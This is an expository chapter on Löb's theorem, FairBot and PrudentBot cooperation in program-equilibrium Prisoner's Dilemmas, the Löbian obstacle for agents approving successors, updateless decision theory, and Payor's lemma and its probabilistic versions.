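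### Provability and its rules

Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is a standard set of axioms for reasoning about whole numbers. Because logicians can code any text as a number, PA can express claims about programs and proofs, such as "this program cooperates with that one" or "PA proves *x*", as statements of arithmetic. Logicians write "PA proves *x*" as □*x* and "if *x*, then *y*" as *x* → *y*.

The proof of Löb's theorem uses three facts about □.

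- *Necessitation*: if PA proves *x*, then PA proves □*x*. A proof is a finite text, so PA can check it line by line and confirm that it exists.
- *Distribution*: PA proves □(*x* → *y*) → (□*x* → □*y*). Anyone who has a proof of *x* → *y* and a proof of *x* can join them to make a proof of *y*.
- PA proves □*x* → □□*x*. In other words, PA can show for itself that whatever is provable is provably provable.

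Necessitation applies only to statements that PA proves. It does not mean that every true statement has a proof in PA, which is false.

The proof also needs the self-referring sentence. For any statement *x*, there is a sentence Ψ for which PA proves

Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → *x*),

where the double arrow means that each side implies the other. Put in words, Ψ is the sentence "if this sentence is provable, then *x*".

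### Löb's theorem

Anyone who trusts PA will accept that if *x* is provable, then *x* is true, whatever *x* may be. One might expect PA to prove □*x* → *x* for every *x* too. Löb's theorem, which the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, shows that it does so only when it can already prove *x*:

If PA proves □*x* → *x*, then PA proves *x*.

To prove the theorem, suppose that PA proves □*x* → *x*. PA then proves each of the following lines.

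1. Ψ ↔ (□Ψ → *x*). We chose Ψ to make this true.
2. Ψ → (□Ψ → *x*). This is the left-to-right half of line 1.
3. □(Ψ → (□Ψ → *x*)). PA has proved line 2, so by necessitation it proves that line 2 is provable.
4. □Ψ → □(□Ψ → *x*). By distribution, if Ψ is provable, then so is the statement that line 2 derives from it.
5. □Ψ → (□□Ψ → □*x*). This is distribution again, applied to the right-hand side of line 4.
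6. □Ψ → □□Ψ. This is the third fact about □.
7. □Ψ → □*x*. Line 6 supplies the □□Ψ that line 5 asks for, so if Ψ is provable, *x* is provable.
8. □Ψ → *x*. By our assumption, if *x* is provable, then *x* holds.
9. Ψ. Line 8 is exactly the right-hand side of line 1, so Ψ follows.
10. □Ψ. PA has now proved Ψ, so by necessitation it proves that Ψ is provable.
11. *x*. Line 10 supplies the condition in line 8.

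The proof uses the assumption only at line 8, but it can't get past line 7 without it. A proof that needed no assumption would work for any *x*, including false ones. If we could replace "provable" with "true" in Ψ, we would need no assumption, because "if *x* is true, then *x*" holds for every *x*. We could then use the sentence "If this sentence is true, then the moon is cheese" to prove that the moon is cheese, which is known as Curry's paradox.

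Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, retell a story by the logician Raymond Smullyan that makes the theorem less strange. A cure works only if the patient believes it will, and the patient knows that if she believes it will work, it will. If her beliefs follow the same rules as PA's proofs, Löb's theorem implies that she will believe the cure will work, and so it will. A real patient's beliefs may not follow those rules, but programs that search for proofs in PA must.

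### FairBot

FairBot cooperates if it finds a proof in PA that its opponent cooperates with it, and defects otherwise. It can refer to itself by the same device that Howard used. Suppose two people write FairBots separately, perhaps in different programming languages. Let *A* be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second", let *B* be "the second cooperates with the first", and let *E* be "both cooperate" (*A* and *B*). PA proves each of the following lines.

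1. □*A* → *B*. The second FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that the first one does.
2. □*B* → *A*. The first FairBot follows the same rule.
3. □*E* → (□*A* and □*B*). A proof that both cooperate contains a proof that each of them does.
4. □*E* → *E*. If *E* is provable, then *A* and *B* are both provable by line 3, so both programs cooperate by lines 1 and 2.
5. *E*. This follows from line 4 by Löb's theorem.

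Since PA proves *E*, it also proves *A* and *B*. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof that the other will cooperate, and so cooperates. The programmer Vladimir Slepnev first proved this result in an unpublished draft, and Barasz and colleagues published his proof with his permission.

Critch and his co-authors have asked about 100 computer science graduate students and academics what happens when two FairBots meet, if each gives up after checking all proofs up to some large length. After about five minutes' discussion, around 95% wrongly guessed that the search would fail and both programs would defect. A common argument is that a proof of cooperation would have to show that the other program finds a proof, which would have to show that the first program finds a proof, and so on, so it could never be finite. Löb's proof avoids this regress in only eleven lines because Ψ refers to itself.

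Unlike two players who simply copy each other, two FairBots cannot both defect, because each would have to miss a proof that exists.

DefectBot always defects, so FairBot finds no proof that it will cooperate and defects too, and both get 1. CooperateBot always cooperates, which is easy to prove, so FairBot cooperates with it and both get 2, though FairBot could have got 3 by defecting.

### PrudentBot and what it corrects

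Barasz and colleagues regard that missing point as a defect in FairBot, since CooperateBot would cooperate anyway. They propose PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and defects against DefectBot. CooperateBot fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it and gets 3.

PrudentBot has to run the second test in a stronger system than PA. FairBot, for example, defects against DefectBot because there is no proof that DefectBot cooperates. But showing that no such proof exists requires assuming that PA is consistent, because an inconsistent system proves everything. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove its own consistency. *Math for AI safety* (2026) points out that this theorem is a special case of Löb's theorem. If *x* is a contradiction, such as 0 = 1, then □*x* → *x* amounts to the claim that PA is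 consistent, so if PA proved it, then by Löb's theorem PA would also prove 0 = 1.

PrudentBot therefore uses PA for the first test and PA+1 for the second. PA+1 is PA with the added axiom that PA is consistent. PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, and PA can verify that PA+1 proves this. Since FairBot passes the second test, PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot if it can prove that FairBot cooperates with it. FairBot follows the same rule with PrudentBot, so the five-line proof applies again and both cooperate. PA+1 also proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot, so two PrudentBots cooperate for the same reason.

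The table gives the payoff to the program on the left when it plays each of the programs along the top.

| | CooperateBot | DefectBot | CliqueBot | FairBot | PrudentBot | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CooperateBot | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| DefectBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| CliqueBot | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| FairBot | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| PrudentBot | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 9 |

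The totals would change with a different mix of opponents, but PrudentBot does at least as well as FairBot and DefectBot in every column. Critch and colleagues suggest that PrudentBots could also make it harder for DefectBots to survive by driving CooperateBots out of a population, because in this table DefectBot gets more than 1 only from CooperateBot.

Barasz and colleagues defend defecting against a program that always cooperates, even though it may seem harsh. They give the example of someone who has a cold and is deciding whether to go out. The virus could mutate and put her in hospital, where it would have a small chance of causing an outbreak, but it almost certainly won't. On paper, she is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with a virus that "cooperates", but nobody thinks she should repay it by going out and infecting her friends.

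The example works because the virus cannot predict her and nobody cares about its interests. A lender who lends to everyone cannot predict the borrower either, but most people would think it wrong to cheat the lender. An instrumental reason cannot rest on that moral judgement. FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot, while PrudentBot defects against it and scores higher, just as a borrower does best by cheating lenders he knows will lend to anyone.

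### Robustness, and what the proofs assume

Barasz and colleagues call a program unexploitable if it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it. FairBot and PrudentBot are both unexploitable, because they cooperate only when they find a proof that the opponent will cooperate. Two FairBots are therefore in equilibrium. Each programmer already gets 2 from mutual cooperation, and switching to another program could never get them the 3 for defecting against a cooperator.

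CliqueBot is also unexploitable, but FairBot cooperates with many more programs. Two FairBots can use different programming languages and even different systems of axioms, as long as the systems have enough in common for the proof to work in both. Barasz and colleagues give an example in which one system assumes that PA is consistent and the other assumes that it is not.

The paper proves more general results about "modal agents", whose choices depend only on what they can prove about how the opponent behaves towards them and towards certain simpler programs. A modal agent treats two opponents alike if PA proves that they always behave alike. FairBot and PrudentBot are modal agents, but CliqueBot is not, since it defects against a reworded copy of itself.

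Another result explains why PrudentBot checks how its opponent treats DefectBot. If a modal agent looks only at how its opponent treats it, and PA proves that the agent cooperates with FairBot, then the agent must also cooperate with CooperateBot. This is because PA can then also prove that FairBot cooperates in return, so both opponents provably cooperate with the agent. The agent can tell them apart only by checking how they treat a third program.

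In *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, Oesterheld (2022) asked whether cooperative programs built on different principles would cooperate with one another. He compared FairBot, a version of PrudentBot, a program that looks for a proof that its own cooperation would imply the other's, and a program that usually simulates its opponent. With suitable settings, every pair of these programs cooperates and is in equilibrium, although CliqueBot doesn't cooperate with any of them. The result is good evidence that cooperation between programs doesn't depend on their programmers having had the same idea.

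All these results assume that each program sees the other's true source code. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, study programs that have only partial information. If both authors can always change what their program does without changing what the other program sees, equilibria without randomisation have the same outcomes as in the original game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, that means mutual defection, because an author could replace a cooperative program with one that looks the same but defects, and the other program would still cooperate. This is the problem of sensitivity again, and reading source code solves it only if that code is what will actually run.

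The proofs also assume an unlimited search. No computer program can decide, for every statement, whether PA proves it, so FairBot as defined here is an idealisation. LaVictoire and colleagues describe it as consulting an oracle for which statements are provable. A FairBot that searches only proofs up to a fixed length is an ordinary program, and two of them still cooperate if the limit is high enough.

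A FairBot is unexploitable only if its proof system is sound, meaning that everything it proves is true. Suppose a FairBot uses PA with the added axiom that PA is inconsistent, and its opponent cooperates if PA proves 0 = 1 and defects otherwise. If PA is consistent, this opponent always defects. But the FairBot's false axiom lets it prove that the opponent will cooperate, so it cooperates and gets a payoff of 0.

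### Two programs that prove each other's defection

The proof that two FairBots cooperate doesn't depend on cooperation being good for them. Critch and colleagues show this with a program called CUPOD, for "cooperate unless proof of defection". It defects if it finds a proof that its opponent will defect, and otherwise cooperates. As long as its proof system is sound, CUPOD never defects against an opponent that cooperates with it.

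Two CUPODs nevertheless defect against each other. Let *F* be "both defect". A proof of *F* gives each program a proof that the other defects, so both defect. PA therefore proves □*F* → *F*, and by Löb's theorem it proves *F*. Each program finds the proof and defects. Critch and colleagues prove this for programs that search for proofs up to a large fixed length, using a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length.

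In both cases, a proof that the programs will take an action would make them take it, so by Löb's theorem they do. That action is cooperation for two FairBots and defection for two CUPODs. Two CUPODs therefore do worse than two FairBots, even though CUPODs cooperate by default.

CUPOD does worse still against FairBot. Critch and colleagues conjectured that FairBot would defect and CUPOD would cooperate, and Duclaux and colleagues have now proved it for length-limited versions of both programs, in a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. Swapping "cooperate" and "defect" throughout a proof in this system gives another valid proof of the same length. The swap also exchanges FairBot with CUPOD, and the statement FairBot tries to prove with the one CUPOD tries to prove, so either both searches succeed or both fail. If both succeeded, FairBot would cooperate and CUPOD would defect,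 which is impossible because FairBot is unexploitable. Both searches therefore fail, so FairBot defects by default and gets 3, while CUPOD cooperates by default and gets 0.

Two CUPODs both defect, but they are not in equilibrium. Either author could raise her payoff from 1 to 3 by submitting a FairBot instead, or to 2 by submitting CooperateBot, because a CUPOD cooperates when it finds no proof of defection.

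Critch and colleagues think that something similar could happen between human institutions. Two firms may cooperate mainly because neither understands the other well enough to predict betrayal, and start to defect once they open their books. They recommend that institutions which expect to become more transparent first adopt a policy closer to FairBot's. The analogy is plausible, but the theorem applies to firms only if their staff reason about one another roughly as these programs do.

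### Binmore's objection

Binmore did not think that letting players read each other's programs made it rational to cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma. In a passage that Barasz and colleagues quote, he argues that a player must be ready for opponents who reason differently, and that "rational behavior should include the capacity to exploit bad play by the opponents". A player without this capacity is like a bridge expert who usually loses but insists that he played correctly and would have won if the others had too.

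This is a good objection to Rapoport's argument that two rational players will cooperate because they must both reach the same answer. That argument gives no guidance about an opponent who reasons badly. The objection has less force against FairBot, which doesn't assume that its opponent resembles it, though FairBot does fail to exploit CooperateBot. Barasz and colleagues do not answer Binmore by name, but PrudentBot is in effect their answer, since it gains the extra point by defecting against CooperateBot and still cooperates with FairBot.

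No program can exploit FairBot, though Binmore could reply that PrudentBot should do so too. A program that defects against FairBot gets 1, because FairBot finds no proof that it will cooperate and therefore defects as well. The argument that defection is always better depends on the other player's move staying the same when one's own move changes. In the program game, an author who submits a different program may change what the other program does. The results therefore do not refute the case for defection in the original game, where neither move can depend on the other player's program.

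No program could exploit every kind of bad play and still do as well as possible against everyone else, because for any program, someone can write an opponent that defects against it and cooperates with all others. Most such opponents would be pointless, but some would have an understandable purpose. For example, a Protector could cooperate only with programs that it can prove cooperate with CooperateBot. FairBot gets 2 from a Protector and PrudentBot gets 1. PrudentBot gains 1 over FairBot whenever it exploits a CooperateBot and loses 1 whenever it meets a Protector, so it does better only if it meets more CooperateBots than Protectors.

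### What a rational author would submit

In the program game, several steps of the argument for trustworthiness hold by construction. Each program models the other, and a FairBot's model depends on what the other program will actually do. A program also can't change after its opponent has chosen to cooperate, so it can't secure that cooperation and then switch to defecting.

A programmer who follows causal decision theory could submit FairBot without giving up her theory, because her choice of program affects what the other program does. But once FairBot has proved that the other program will cooperate, defecting would yield a payoff of 3 instead of 2. Her reason for submitting FairBot therefore doesn't settle the dispute about whether an agent has a reason to carry out a good policy.

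A rational author also doesn't have to aim for a cooperative equilibrium just because one exists. Duclaux and colleagues show that any equilibrium of the original game that doesn't involve randomising is still an equilibrium when the players submit programs. If both authors submit DefectBot, neither can gain by switching, because DefectBot defects against everything.

Mutual defection is a weak equilibrium, however, because an author who switches from DefectBot to PrudentBot loses nothing against a DefectBot. If she expects to face a DefectBot 99% of the time and a FairBot 1% of the time, DefectBot gets her 1 on average and PrudentBot gets her 1.01. Gauthier's constrained maximisers did badly when they were this rare, unless they could judge other people with 99% accuracy. PrudentBot makes no mistakes, so it can do better than DefectBot even when it is rare.

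This gives her a reason to prefer PrudentBot if she thinks the other author will submit one of the programs in the table. It does not prove that PrudentBot is always the better choice. DefectBot would do better against a program that cooperated only with DefectBot, and a long search for proofs might lower her payoff by more than 0.01. Barasz and colleagues ask whether their results imply that sufficiently intelligent and rational agents will cooperate in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, and they answer "no, not yet". They claim only to have shown that a decision theory that leads to such cooperation is possible.

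The authors may also disagree about how to share the gains. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can produce any outcome the players' strategies allow, as long as each player gets at least the payoff the others could limit her to. In the Prisoner's Dilemma that payoff is 1. Suppose Column's author wants Row to cooperate every time while Column cooperates only 60% of the time. Row would average 1.2 and Column 2.4. This can be an equilibrium if each program checks the other's text and defects when it isn't the expected text, since Row's author would then get at most 1 by submitting anything else. But if she submits a FairBot, hoping for 2 each, Column's program will defect because the text doesn't match. FairBot will find no proof that Column cooperates, so it will defect too, and both authors will get 1.

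## Why a reasoner cannot simply trust itself, and what Payor's lemma adds

A FairBot cooperates whenever it finds a proof that its opponent will cooperate, so it is only as safe as its proof system. Löb's theorem, which is used to show that two FairBots cooperate, also implies that a FairBot cannot prove that its own proofs are reliable.

*Logical trust* is a reasoner's belief that its own proofs, or another reasoner's, are reliable. In symbols it is □(□*x* → *x*), meaning that the reasoner can prove that if *x* is provable, then *x* is true. The lender's trust in the borrower concerns his conduct instead. A borrower might deserve either kind of trust without deserving the other. An honest borrower, for example, might be so bad at arithmetic that he borrows more than he can repay.

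### What a system can prove about its own proofs

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove □*x* → *x* only for statements *x* that it already proves, so the guarantee adds nothing. If it proved □*x* → *x* for every statement *x*, it would prove every statement, including 0 = 1.

*Math for AI safety* separates what PA proves about itself from what we believe about PA from outside. Someone who believes that PA proves only truths may well be right. She can add this belief to PA as new axioms, □*x* → *x* for every *x*, where □ still means "provable in PA". The resulting system is stronger and proves that PA is reliable. But Löb's theorem applies to the stronger system too, so that system can't prove that its own proofs are reliable. Adding another layer of axioms would create a third system that could prove the second reliable, but not itself.

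### Approving a successor

Suppose a bank's lending program makes a loan only if it can prove that the loan is safe for the bank. An engineer offers to replace it with a faster program that uses the same axioms and rule. The old program will approve the replacement only if it can prove that the new program's loans will be safe.

The old program can read the new program's code and prove that the new one never lends without first proving that the loan is safe. It must then prove that if the new program has proved a loan safe, the loan is safe (□*x* → *x*). Since both programs use the same axioms, the old one can prove this only for loans it can prove safe itself. It would have to check every loan in advance, which defeats the purpose of having a faster successor. The same difficulty arises if the program has to decide whether to leave itself running tomorrow.

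Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff called this problem the Löbian obstacle in a 2013 draft. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) describes their set-up as a sequence of agents, each of which must prove that creating the next one will achieve a given goal. The layers of axioms help only for a limited number of successors. An agent with ten layers on top of PA can approve a successor with nine, which can approve one with eight, and so on. The tenth successor reasons in plain PA and can approve only a still weaker one.

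The decline can be avoided. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two infinite sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a level of deductive power fixed at the start. The paper offers a further solution based on whether a statement is assertible instead of whether it is provable. It also notes that the problem is much easier if the successor may only think and not act. For a machine that rewrites itself, this could mean putting some parts of its code off limits.

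Another approach is to change the logic. Many logics of knowledge include □*x* → *x* as an axiom, with □ meaning "the agent knows that", and they become inconsistent if Löb's theorem also holds in them. The logic of provability keeps the theorem and gives up the axiom. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) argues that an agent reasoning with provability logic doesn't much resemble a rational human dealing with the outside world, and proposes other logics. It is an open question whether agents built on them would cooperate in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

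If the lending program assumes its own soundness, as people do, and this assumption affects what it approves, the assumption works like an extra axiom. The program can then approve successors that lack the assumption, but it still can't prove that a successor which shares it is reliable.

Demanding proof may itself be the mistake. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* cites Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter's criticism that logical reasoning is far less efficient than probabilistic reasoning for systems that deal with the real world. It adds that proofs about the world depend on assumed probabilities, so are no more reliable than statistical calculations. This is clearly true of the bank, since nobody can prove that a borrower will repay.

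### Trust between earlier and later selves

Stuart Armstrong noticed in 2013 that Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic reasoning. This removes an obstacle to self-trust but doesn't show that probabilistic reasoners would trust themselves. In *Understanding Trust* (2025), Demski, Hsia and Rapoport try to show this for agents that maximise expected utility. By their definition, one decision-maker trusts another, relative to some set of possible changes, if it would not prefer to make any of those changes given the power to do so. A property "tiles" if an agent's earlier selves trust its later selves to keep it.

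Many causal decision theorists fail this test. The borrower who follows causal decision theory and would take a drug to stop himself defaulting does not trust himself to repay once he has the money. Demski and colleagues say that causal decision theory fails in Newcomb's problem for the same kind of reason, since it recommends switching to a different theory.

Their own results concern *updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009. An updateless agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before learning which situation it would be in. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads he asks the agent for 10 dollars, and on tails he gives it 100 dollars if it would have paid on heads. After seeing heads, a causal or evidential decision theorist keeps the 10 dollars, but an updateless agent pays, because the policy of paying gains 45 dollars on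 average (half of 100 minus half of 10). An updateless agent would also repay a lender who had predicted its behavior well.

UDT 1.0 chooses the best response to each situation separately, while the later version, UDT 1.1, chooses a complete policy covering every situation at once. The difference matters when an agent has to coordinate with itself. Suppose an agent must press a red or a green button, then forgets its choice and is told to choose again. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. An agent using UDT 1.1 chooses green twice, but one using UDT 1.0 chooses red in the second round if it thinks the chance that it chose green in the first was below one third.

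Demski and colleagues first prove that UDT 1.1 never strictly prefers a policy that involves modifying itself. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that it responds only to how an agent behaves. A robot that would gain by rewiring itself could instead pretend to do so and then act as the rewired robot would have, and in a fair world the two policies are worth the same.

A world that punished programs for the language they were written in would be unfair. A world where lenders distrusted calculated honesty would also be unfair, so the theorem doesn't rule out a borrower changing his motives to suit those lenders.

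The authors are not satisfied with this result, because one big calculation settles everything and no decision-maker has to trust another. They want to meet what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean Principle, which says that a theory of trust must allow for a truster who can't predict exactly what the other will do. The lending program has to approve a faster successor without working out all its loans. So they prove a similar result for UDT 1.0, on five assumptions:

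- Each self-modification changes a single response to some other situation, and never forces a further self-modification.
- Modifying itself is worth the same to the agent as pretending to do so and then giving the new response anyway.
- The agent knows that it will choose by the same rule in other situations, though not what it will choose.
- It expects the choices it makes separately to fit together.
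- When it knows only that a future choice will be the best one, it values that choice at least as highly as if it knew which one it was.

The proof compares a self-modification with the best the agent can do without one. By the second assumption, the agent does no better by modifying itself than by taking some pair of ordinary actions, one now and one in the other situation. The agent expects to choose its part of the best pair when the time comes, so it gains nothing by modifying itself.

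The argument relies heavily on the last assumption, which Demski and colleagues compare to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what it is. They admit that this comes close to violating the Vingean Principle. The agent must also assign probabilities to statements about its own probabilities, which can lead to paradox. Demski and colleagues call their results mathematical sketches.

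A more realistic agent would also be unsure about mathematics it had not yet worked out. Demski and colleagues start from logical induction, a method that assigns probabilities to unproved statements. If these probabilities were used as share prices, no trader with limited computing power and bounded losses could make unlimited profits. But the early probabilities can be almost anything. An updateless agent acts on what it would have wanted at the outset, which is a poor guide if it had hardly begun to think by then. Demski and colleagues have only conjectures about how to fix this.

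Trust in this sense also doesn't imply that others should trust the agent. A borrower who plans to cheat every lender who can't detect it may be content with what his future self will do.

### Payor's lemma in six lines

The failure of Löb's theorem for probabilistic reasoners has a cost. Such reasoners escape the Löbian obstacle, but they also lose the proof that two FairBots cooperate. In February 2023 Critch published *Modal Fixpoint Cooperation without Löb's Theorem*, which obtains cooperation from a simpler result by James Payor:

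If PA proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*, then PA proves *x*.

Suppose that PA proves □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. PA then proves each of the following lines.

1. *x* → (□*x* → *x*). If *x* is true, then it is true whether or not it is provable.
2. □*x* → □(□*x* → *x*). This follows from line 1 by necessitation and distribution.
3. □(□*x* → *x*) → *x*. This is our assumption.
4. □*x* → *x*. Line 2 takes us from □*x* to □(□*x* → *x*), and line 3 takes us from there to *x*.
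5. □(□*x* → *x*). PA has proved line 4, so by necessitation it proves that line 4 is provable.
6. *x*. Line 5 supplies the condition in line 3.

Line 4 is the premise of Löb's theorem, so we could finish by applying that theorem. Payor's proof instead uses its own assumption a second time, so it doesn't need Ψ, the self-referring sentence in the proof of Löb's theorem. Ψ creates a loop between a statement and its own provability, and Payor's assumption already contains such a loop for *x*. The proof also doesn't need the third fact about □, that whatever is provable is provably provable.

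The shorter proof requires a stronger premise. Löb's theorem requires only that a proof of *x* would make *x* true, while Payor's lemma requires *x* to follow from logical trust about *x*, which the agents' designer has to ensure. Because its premise is stronger, the lemma doesn't settle an earlier conjecture by Critch and colleagues that Löb's theorem itself can be proved without Ψ, using a proof that refers to itself as a whole.

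### Three agents who check the group

Critch applies the lemma to groups. Suppose three farmers have 100 each. Any money they put into a common fund doubles, and all three share the fund equally. If all three contribute, each ends with 200. If one keeps his money while the others contribute, he ends with 233 and they end with 133 each. If nobody contributes, they all keep their 100. Each farmer does better by keeping his money, whatever the others do, so this is a three-player Prisoner's Dilemma.

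The farmers send programs that can read each other's code. Let *E* be "all three contribute", and let □*x* mean that all three programs' proof systems prove *x*. The systems may differ, as long as each includes PA. Each program contributes if its own system proves □*E* → *E*, which means that the group will cooperate if all three systems prove that it will.

1. □(□*E* → *E*) → *E*. If all three systems prove □*E* → *E*, then all three programs contribute.
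2. *E*. This follows from line 1 by Payor's lemma.

Critch counts about six lines of logic for the whole argument, compared with about eighteen for an argument that first proves Löb's theorem. The programs could also use a rule more like FairBot's, where each contributes if it can prove that the other two will. All three would still contribute, but the proof would be longer because it has to cover what each program proves about what the others prove.

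A commenter on Critch's post worried about a gap in the rule. The statement "if *E* is provable, then *E*" is automatically true when *E* is not provable, so a program that proved there was no argument for cooperation would contribute anyway, which seems self-destructive.

When all three programs use PA, the limit on logical trust protects the two honest ones. Suppose the third always keeps its money. PA can prove that *E* is false, so proving □*E* → *E* would mean proving that PA has no proof of *E*. That would amount to PA proving its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out. So the honest programs find no proof and keep their money.

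The protection can fail if one program uses a stronger system. Suppose the first uses PA+1 and the other two use PA. Since PA+1 assumes that PA is consistent, it proves that PA has no proof of *E*, and the first program contributes. It ends with 67, while the other two have 167 each. The kind of cooperation Critch describes as unexploitable is therefore unexploitable only if no member's system can prove that another member's system is consistent.

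### Looking two worlds deep

A *Kripke frame* is a set of possible worlds connected by arrows, and □*x* is true in a world if *x* is true in every world its arrows lead to. LessWrong's *Payor's Lemma* page lists a March 2026 treatment that uses these frames to make the proof more intuitive. We can think of an arrow as leading from a world to one that a player in it imagines.

Let *A* and *B* be the statements that a first and a second program cooperate. The first program cooperates exactly when it can prove □*A* → *B*, meaning that the second will cooperate if the first's cooperation is provable. The second follows the same rule with *A* and *B* exchanged. Both rules hold in every world.

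Suppose that the first program defects in some world. Then □*A* → *B* has no proof in that world, so an arrow leads from it to a second world where □*A* is true and *B* is false. Since the second program defects there, an arrow leads from the second world to a third, where □*B* is true and *A* is false. But □*A* is true in the second world, so *A* must be true in the third, which is a contradiction. The first program therefore cooperates in every world, and by the same reasoning so does the second.

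In the second world, the first player imagines the second player, and in the third world, that imagined player imagines the first. The regress stops there because the first player began by supposing that its own cooperation was provable. According to the 2026 treatment, the same method takes four worlds for two ordinary FairBots. A commenter on Critch's post had already proved Payor's lemma in the same two steps.

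This approach still assumes that both programs' code is known and that the search for proofs is unlimited. On those assumptions, the new program behaves the same as FairBot. Another comment under Critch's post shows that it cooperates exactly when the other program's cooperation is provable. Proving that it defects against DefectBot again requires assuming that PA is consistent.

Payor's *Some constructions for proof-based cooperation without Löb* gives five related designs. The weakness of the first is that it requires one player, A, to know that the other, B, will cooperate only for reasons A can verify.

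### Reality, belief, reliability and trust

Demski's *Comparing Payor & Löb*, from November 2025, restates both results in ordinary words.

| Term | In symbols | In the farmers' case |
|---|---|---|
| Reality | *x* | All three contribute |
| Belief | □*x* | It is provable that all three will contribute |
| Reliability | □*x* → *x* | If that is provable, they will contribute |
| Trust | □(□*x* → *x*) | It is provable that they are reliable in this way |

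In these terms, Löb's theorem is that trust gives you belief, and Payor's lemma is that you have belief if you can prove that trust leads to reality. The converses also hold. In particular, belief always gives you trust (line 2 of Payor's proof), so trust and belief are equivalent for a system like PA. This sounds discouraging, because a reasoner can then trust its proofs about *x* only when it already believes *x*.

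But agents can use these results to bring about outcomes they want. They can arrange for a good outcome to happen if they believe it will, using Löb's theorem, or if they trust themselves about it, using Payor's lemma. Critch's *Payor's Lemma in Natural Language* uses "trustworthiness" for what Demski calls reliability. This property is much narrower than a trustworthy disposition, since it requires only that a group do what it has proved it will do.

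Demski's main complaint about cooperation based on Löb's theorem is that it is fragile. A reasoner who thinks PA and PA+1 are both very probably sound would expect the choice between them to matter little, yet that choice can determine whether two agents cooperate. Trust and belief are also no longer equivalent under uncertainty. For example, a weather forecaster can be confident that her forecasts are accurate and still give rain tomorrow a 5% chance.

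### From proof to probability

In his March 2023 post *Probabilistic Payor Lemma*, Demski looked for a probabilistic version of the lemma. This version replaces "provable" with "more than *c* likely", where *c* is a fixed number between 0 and 1, such as 0.9. He assumes that any statement the system proves has probability 1, and that the system can prove this. He also assumes that if the system proves *x* → *y*, it proves that *y* is at least as likely as *x*.

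The second assumption gives a weak form of distribution. If *x* → *y* is proved, then *y* is more than 90% likely whenever *x* is. Ordinary distribution would require the same when *x* → *y* is only more than 90% likely. That fails because if *x* and *x* → *y* are each just over 90% likely, *y* might be only just over 80% likely. In general, the threshold falls from *c* to 2*c* − 1.

Löb's proof fails at its fifth line, which applies distribution to a statement the system has not proved. Payor's proof uses distribution only at line 2, where the system has already proved line 1. The weak form of distribution is enough for that step, and the other five lines remain valid.

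Demski regarded this result as provisional because he could not show that a sensible theory of probability would satisfy his assumptions without contradiction. Although the assumptions look harmless, they describe a system that reasons about its own probabilities, so it has to handle sentences like "this sentence is less than 50% likely".

In *Self-Referential Probabilistic Logic Admits the Payor's Lemma*, Kumar (2023) tried to fill this gap with a logic, developed by Christiano and others, that is known to be consistent. Kumar's agents can require different degrees of confidence. If three farmers' programs have thresholds of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9, they all use 0.9 as the standard for what the group believes. Each program contributes if it is confident enough, by its own threshold, that group belief in cooperation would lead to cooperation. The probabilistic lemma then implies that they all contribute.

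The argument assumes that a statement has probability 1 exactly when it is provable. Demski objected that this is false in Christiano's logic, which has to give probability 1 to the sentence "this sentence is less than 100% likely". That sentence is then false and has no proof. Kumar later added a note calling the post's framing somewhat confused but standing by some of its intuitions. The probabilities also cannot be computed. A follow-up, *Probabilistic Logic <> Oracles*, concedes that the underlying logic is consistent but has undesirable properties. In May 2026 LessWrong still described the probabilistic version as a possibility.

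If some version holds, it may still apply when partners are unreliable. A comment under Kumar's post considers agents who only probably cooperate when their condition is met. If each of three agents is more than 90% likely to cooperate, the chance that all three do is more than 70%. Demski replied that the conclusion is weaker in this case. The system would prove only that cooperation is likely according to the agents' own probabilities, so an observer should expect cooperation only if those probabilities are accurate.

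### Predictions that people make come true

Neither result requires *x* to be desirable, as the two CUPODs showed, and the danger of making a bad *x* true is greater for agents who act on what is merely likely. A commenter on *Comparing Payor & Löb* objected to calling □*x* → *x* "reliability", because an agent that satisfies it may be making *x* true. The commenter preferred to call it "hope" when *x* is good and "harmful fatalism" when *x* is bad.

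For example, if depositors withdraw their savings whenever they think a bank run is likely, a forecast of a run can cause one, and the forecaster will seem to have been right. The depositors are reliable in Demski's sense, but they would have been better off ignoring the forecast.

Depositors could adopt the opposite policy and keep their money in the bank whenever they expected a run. As the commenter points out, this policy prevents only the belief that a run will happen. If everyone knew that a forecast of a run would stop the run, nobody could believe the forecast, but the bank might still fail for some other reason.

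The commenter compares Payor's lemma, when applied to a group, to an assurance contract, in which each person promises to pay for a project only if the others do too. Such a contract is easier to sign than an unconditional promise, but people should still decide whether they want the project before they sign. Depositors, for example, would all withdraw if they applied Critch's rule to "everyone withdraws" and would all stay if they applied it to "everyone stays".

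## Reasoners with limited time, and programs that run each other

FairBot as first defined searches through proofs of any length. A real program has to stop searching at some point, and the proof that two FairBots cooperate might be too long for either of them to find.

In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) proved that two FairBots still cooperate if each searches far enough. The *Journal of Symbolic Logic* published a version of the result in 2019.

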